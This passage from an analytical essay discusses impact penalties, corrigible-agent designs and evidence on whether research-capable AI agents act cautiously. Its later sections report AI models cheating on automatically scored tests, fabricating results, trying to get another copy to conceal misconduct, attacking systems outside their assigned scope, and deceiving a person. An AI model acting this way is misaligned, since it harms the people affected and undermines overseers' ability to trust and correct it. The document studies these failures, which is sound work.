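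| Plan B: higher banks | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

An agent that judges each plan by its worst case at first prefers to raise the banks. It then talks to residents, studies a town whose river was moved 50 years ago, and rules out the third hypothesis. The worst case is now 12 for the channel and 8 for the banks, so the agent digs the channel. An agent with a fixed penalty of weight 1 scores the channel at 10 − 4 = 6 and the banks at 7.33. Its research changes neither score, so it still refuses to dig.

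If the research is right, the town does 5 points worse on average with the fixed penalty, assuming the first two hypotheses are equally likely. But if the third hypothesis is true, the cautious learner's plan is worth −20 and the penalized agent's is worth 7. The penalty is therefore the better choice if the research has more than about a 16 percent chance of being wrong. A good statistician would normally be wrong less often than that, but an agent with a bad model of human error can be almost certain and still wrong, like the one that misread the town's badly worded ballot. The best argument for keeping a fixed penalty is that it still applies when the agent becomes confident, whether or not that confidence is justified, while learned caution disappears.

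In a 2023 forum exchange, one participant went further and asked whether *any* capable agent would limit its impact, whatever its goal, and called this tendency "natural impact regularization". An agent that solves a big problem by solving smaller ones needs solutions that don't interfere with each other. For example, swapping two pieces of a Rubik's Cube doesn't help if it scrambles the rest. Engineers likewise tend to find a simple tool more elegant than a bloated one. Another participant added that the world consists of parts that mostly don't affect each other, so that electing a different mayor in one city hardly affects the next city. The effects of a plan aimed at one part will therefore tend to stay within that part.

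That participant also gave a reason to expect the opposite. A precise plan works only if the agent's predictions are right, so an agent that wants to be ready for surprises has an incentive to gain broad control over its surroundings. AUP would penalize this because it counts increases in ability, but elegance does not prevent it.

The participants came back to the objection that an agent could make planning easier by paving over the world, since a flat, empty surface is much simpler to predict than a forest. One participant thought this would appeal less to an agent that cares about the whole course of history, because the paving would leave permanent scars, and that systems trained on human writing might be more likely to care about history in this way. The person who started the discussion doubted that the scars would be enough to prevent the paving. He agreed that natural impact regularization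 isn't the same as safety, and had said from the start that it would still allow any change that didn't get in the agent's way.

Dearnaley suggested instead that value learners limit their impact because large changes make their predictions less certain. This answers the literal version of the objection, since a value learner can predict with great confidence that people don't want their forests paved over. But the agent is also uncertain about people's verdicts, and it can reduce that uncertainty either by learning more about people or by making their lives so uniform that their reactions are easy to predict. The second is a milder form of paving over. A value learner would avoid it only if its estimate of human values gave enough weight to variety and to people making up their own minds. Otherwise, its caution would push it towards making people's lives more uniform.

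### Deference and low impact together

Designers can combine a penalty with learned caution. They could subtract the penalty from the agent's worst-case estimate of a plan's value instead of from a fixed task reward. Before doing its research, the river agent would then choose to raise the banks, given a penalty weight of 1. Afterwards, it would score the channel at 12 − 4 = 8 and the banks at 7.33, so it would dig, but only because the estimated benefit had become large enough to outweigh the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest that the agent instead treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask people, without subtracting the penalty at all. The chemical plant's operators would then get to say which waste they mind, and the robot would ask before breaking the distant vase.

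Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts low impact below deference and above usefulness. His agent has five separate scores. In order of priority, they are for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The impact score extends AUP to an agent that can't observe everything. For each auxiliary goal, it compares the value the agent expects before an action with the value it expects afterwards:

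impact = (1/k) × Σᵢ | expected uᵢ before − expected uᵢ after |

Here k is the number of auxiliary goals, and each uᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Nayebi adds the five scores with weights far enough apart that no gain on a lower one can make up for a violation of a higher one. For example, if the task score ranges from −10 to 10, a bad action could gain at most 20 points on the task. To rule out every action with an impact of 0.1 or more, the weight on impact must be more than 20 / 0.1 = 200 times the weight on the task.

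Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the agent's best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth. This holds even if the human is somewhat irrational, or if she and the agent know different things. Both cases caused trouble in the off-switch game. If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the error. But Nayebi also shows that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm on average. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than stopping, and she may not be able to judge this if the plan involves a new technology.

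His theorem for longer tasks is weaker than it appears. It requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes, where γ is how much the agent values a reward one step away relative to one now. The margin for impact can't be larger than the weight on impact, and the sum is more than four times that weight, because the three higher priorities all have larger weights. The requirement can therefore be met only if γ is below 1/9. An agent like that hardly plans ahead, whereas Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996 even for tasks of 20 steps.

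The ranking also makes the design very conservative. In Nayebi's theorems, any change to the auxiliary goals counts as a failure, even one that people have approved. The river agent would fail if it dug the channel, even after a unanimous vote in favor. Designers could fix this by choosing auxiliary goals that matter only for correction, such as keeping the off switch and its power supply working, two of Nayebi's examples. With permission, the agent could then change the river but not its own switch. However, the impact score would no longer protect the fish, so the town would have to rely on the people who give permission to consider them.

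## Whether research-capable AI systems show this caution

People can now check part of Dearnaley's argument, because companies and outside testers give research and engineering work to agents built on language models and publish some of what those agents do. If a scientist's skills bring caution about what people want, AI systems that are better at research should be less likely to exploit a flawed measure or go beyond their instructions.

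Developers trained these agents to predict text, follow instructions and score well on tasks, not to be value learners in Dewey's or Russell's sense. The agents' record can therefore show whether skill alone makes an agent cautious, but not how an equally skilled agent would act if its goal were to find out what people value and provide it.

### How much research they can do

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the original authors grade the results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra credit to spend on experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers fixed one bug in the software that ran them. But the original authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of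 6, both clear rejections.

For one of the questions, about regions of validity, the agent had to design a detector that shows when a model is being used on data unlike its training data. It tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a claim that went well beyond its evidence. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

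The agents had some of the habits on Dearnaley's list. Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own initial ones. But the agents were poor at judging the value of more evidence. AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, though they could have spent it on better experiments.

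The study covered two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared.

Newer models can do more. OpenAI says its agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents still fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

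In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the agents only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended.

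Dearnaley could fairly reply that his argument doesn't apply to these systems because they don't yet have all the abilities he requires of a scientist. But the systems are gaining these abilities one at a time, and an agent that can design experiments to get into a network can do harm before it learns to judge evidence well.

### Honesty about their own results

Agents often behave well when doing research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents started with claims that would have been easier to publish and dropped them when they failed testing. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent, which had been told to check, caught all five. GPT-5.6 Sol stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

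A much larger experiment also found self-correction. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that spent twelve weeks writing papers and reviewing each other's work. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being required to. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

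This gives Dearnaley some support, since the agents doing science picked up a scientist's habit of admitting mistakes. However, most of the experiments used fairly small language models so that anyone could check a result by running the code, and claims about what people want are harder to check.

Other reports are less favorable. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." Le Fil IA's *Neuf agents d'IA testés en recherche autonome sur des questions ouvertes* (2026) describes a test in which nine agents worked on open questions from US national laboratories. Of their 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and several agents claimed to have run experiments they had not run. Le Fil IA's articles are written by AI and published before any person reads them, so these figures need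 confirmation.

If the figures are right, Dearnaley could say that these agents were bad scientists, since none of the 135 papers met the experts' standard. That would be consistent with his argument, but it also means that an agent can produce a lot of work that looks like science without having a scientist's honesty.

### Cheating when a program keeps the score

Agents behave differently when an automatic scoring program decides whether they have succeeded. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

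METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
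|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers reliable. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. Dearnaley expects a capable agent to detect when a measure no longer tracks its target. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently did, since it had to find out how the tests worked before it could exploit them, but it used what it found to raise its score.

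The same model had reported its negative finding honestly in the work by Kirgis and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that their agents had to satisfy reviewers who read the paper, so there was no hidden answer to extract. A single run can't establish this, and METR warns that a task's wording also affects how often models cheat. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an agent careful in one setting will be careful in another.

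Some evidence suggests that the models know people don't want them to cheat. When METR asked models in June 2025 whether their exploits were what the user had wanted, they acknowledged that they weren't. This doesn't prove that the models had this in mind while they were cheating. Concealment is stronger evidence, because an agent that thought it was doing what people wanted would have little reason to hide it. In 2026, OpenAI described incidents to METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

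METR found it reassuring that this behavior was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It also warned that if a later model showed much less of it, the model might only have learned to avoid detection.

### Acting outside the assigned task

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organizations. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive someone into accepting a harmful change to public software. A person caught it, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents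 found and used what earlier ones had left behind.

The agents may have gone beyond the limits partly because they didn't know the rules. The instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't. But, as OpenAI points out, AISI hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The agent in the most serious case also tried to make its earlier activity look harmless when somebody challenged it.

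AISI can't say whether the agents believed that the people they dealt with were real. A value learner that was unsure would have a reason to hold back. Suppose solving the challenge is worth 5, and deceiving a real person to do it subtracts 100. An agent that is 90 percent sure the person is fictional should still expect a net loss from the deception, since 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5. It would need to be more than 95 percent sure before the deception had positive expected value, and a pessimistic agent would need to be surer still.

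AISI then tested for similar behavior entirely inside a simulation, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

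A weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to finish it, so these rates partly reflect ability and don't show that Astra was nearly five times as willing to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may also have recognized the simulation and behaved differently because of it, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test. Still, the more capable model didn't show more restraint in this test.

Astra did act as a value learner should in one respect, by often asking for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. The reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

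If an agent would get the same message whatever it asked, the message is no evidence about what people want. Even if the message left the decision to Astra, an agent that thinks its operators would probably object should decide against the attack.

OpenAI says its own tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both this and AISI's finding could be true, because AISI tested one kind of failure, while OpenAI's claim covers many situations. But a lower overall rate is not very reassuring if the remaining failures are serious. OpenAI concedes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

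### Not knowing and not caring

An agent can act against people's wishes because it doesn't know what they want, or because it knows and pursues something else. In the first case, asking better questions or improving its model of human error should help. In the second, learning more about people might only make the agent better at hiding things from them.

Some of the evidence fits the first explanation. AISI's July instructions left gaps. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had explicit rules about paper length and time for exploration, acknowledged them early on, and later broke them. The researchers think the agents lost track of the rules as the work went on, which would make this more a problem of memory than of motivation.

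The cheating fits the second explanation better, particularly where models also tried to conceal it. Astra's attacks under the narrower instructions are also hard to explain by ignorance, although a model that thought it was playing a game might have assumed nobody would mind. The evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew what people wanted, but it is strong evidence that skill at research and engineering does not by itself make an agent cautious.

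The recent evidence doesn't refute Dearnaley's full argument, which was about agents that want to get human values right. No one has shown that research-capable AI systems want this, and when they knowingly cheat, they resemble the hypothetical electricity maximizer. The evidence supports Dearnaley's later view that motive is the main remaining problem.

### Giving alignment research to the agents

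Dearnaley expects a value learner to want to do alignment research. Current agents do it when people assign it, and they do best when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Wen and others in which agents worked in parallel to improve how a stronger model is trained under a weaker model's supervision. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Wen and others reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison.

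The agents did much worse on an alignment question without a fixed score. One of the two papers in the Kirgis study was about how to control the characters that language models play, which is close to what Dearnaley thinks makes these models hard to align. Graders gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6 and thought one of its findings might be interesting: training a model on just the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. But David Africa, one of the graders, observed that the agent's hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as it discarded each one.

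Giving alignment research a fixed score makes it easier to automate but also gives an agent something to exploit. A model that cheats on coding tests might also cheat on a test of whether it has made another model safer. This cheating would be harder to notice, because nobody has a complete specification of what the safer model should do.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. He worries more about future models trained heavily on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, because such training rewards gaining resources and influence. He still thinks people should aim to have AI do most of the work on the hard parts of alignment, but he gives three reasons why they can't leave the problem entirely to AI. They have to align the automated researcher first, which may require solving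 some of the same problems. If they haven't worked on the hard parts themselves, they won't know what to ask for or be able to judge how well the automated researcher is doing. And in a race between developers, there may be too little time left to do everything at the end.

He also wants safeguards that would stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the research it does, so that people could get useful work from it without trusting it completely. Unlike Dearnaley's original approach, this one doesn't rely on the agent's own caution.

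In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley imagines large numbers of nearly aligned AIs doing millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, while people supply the ideas, plan the research and check the results. This division of labor fits Kirgis and colleagues' finding that their agents were good at engineering and poor at deciding what was worth doing. But people couldn't check that much work, since grading a single paper properly took an expert days. AI reviewers could do some of the checking, and in this study they correctly rejected both papers. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.
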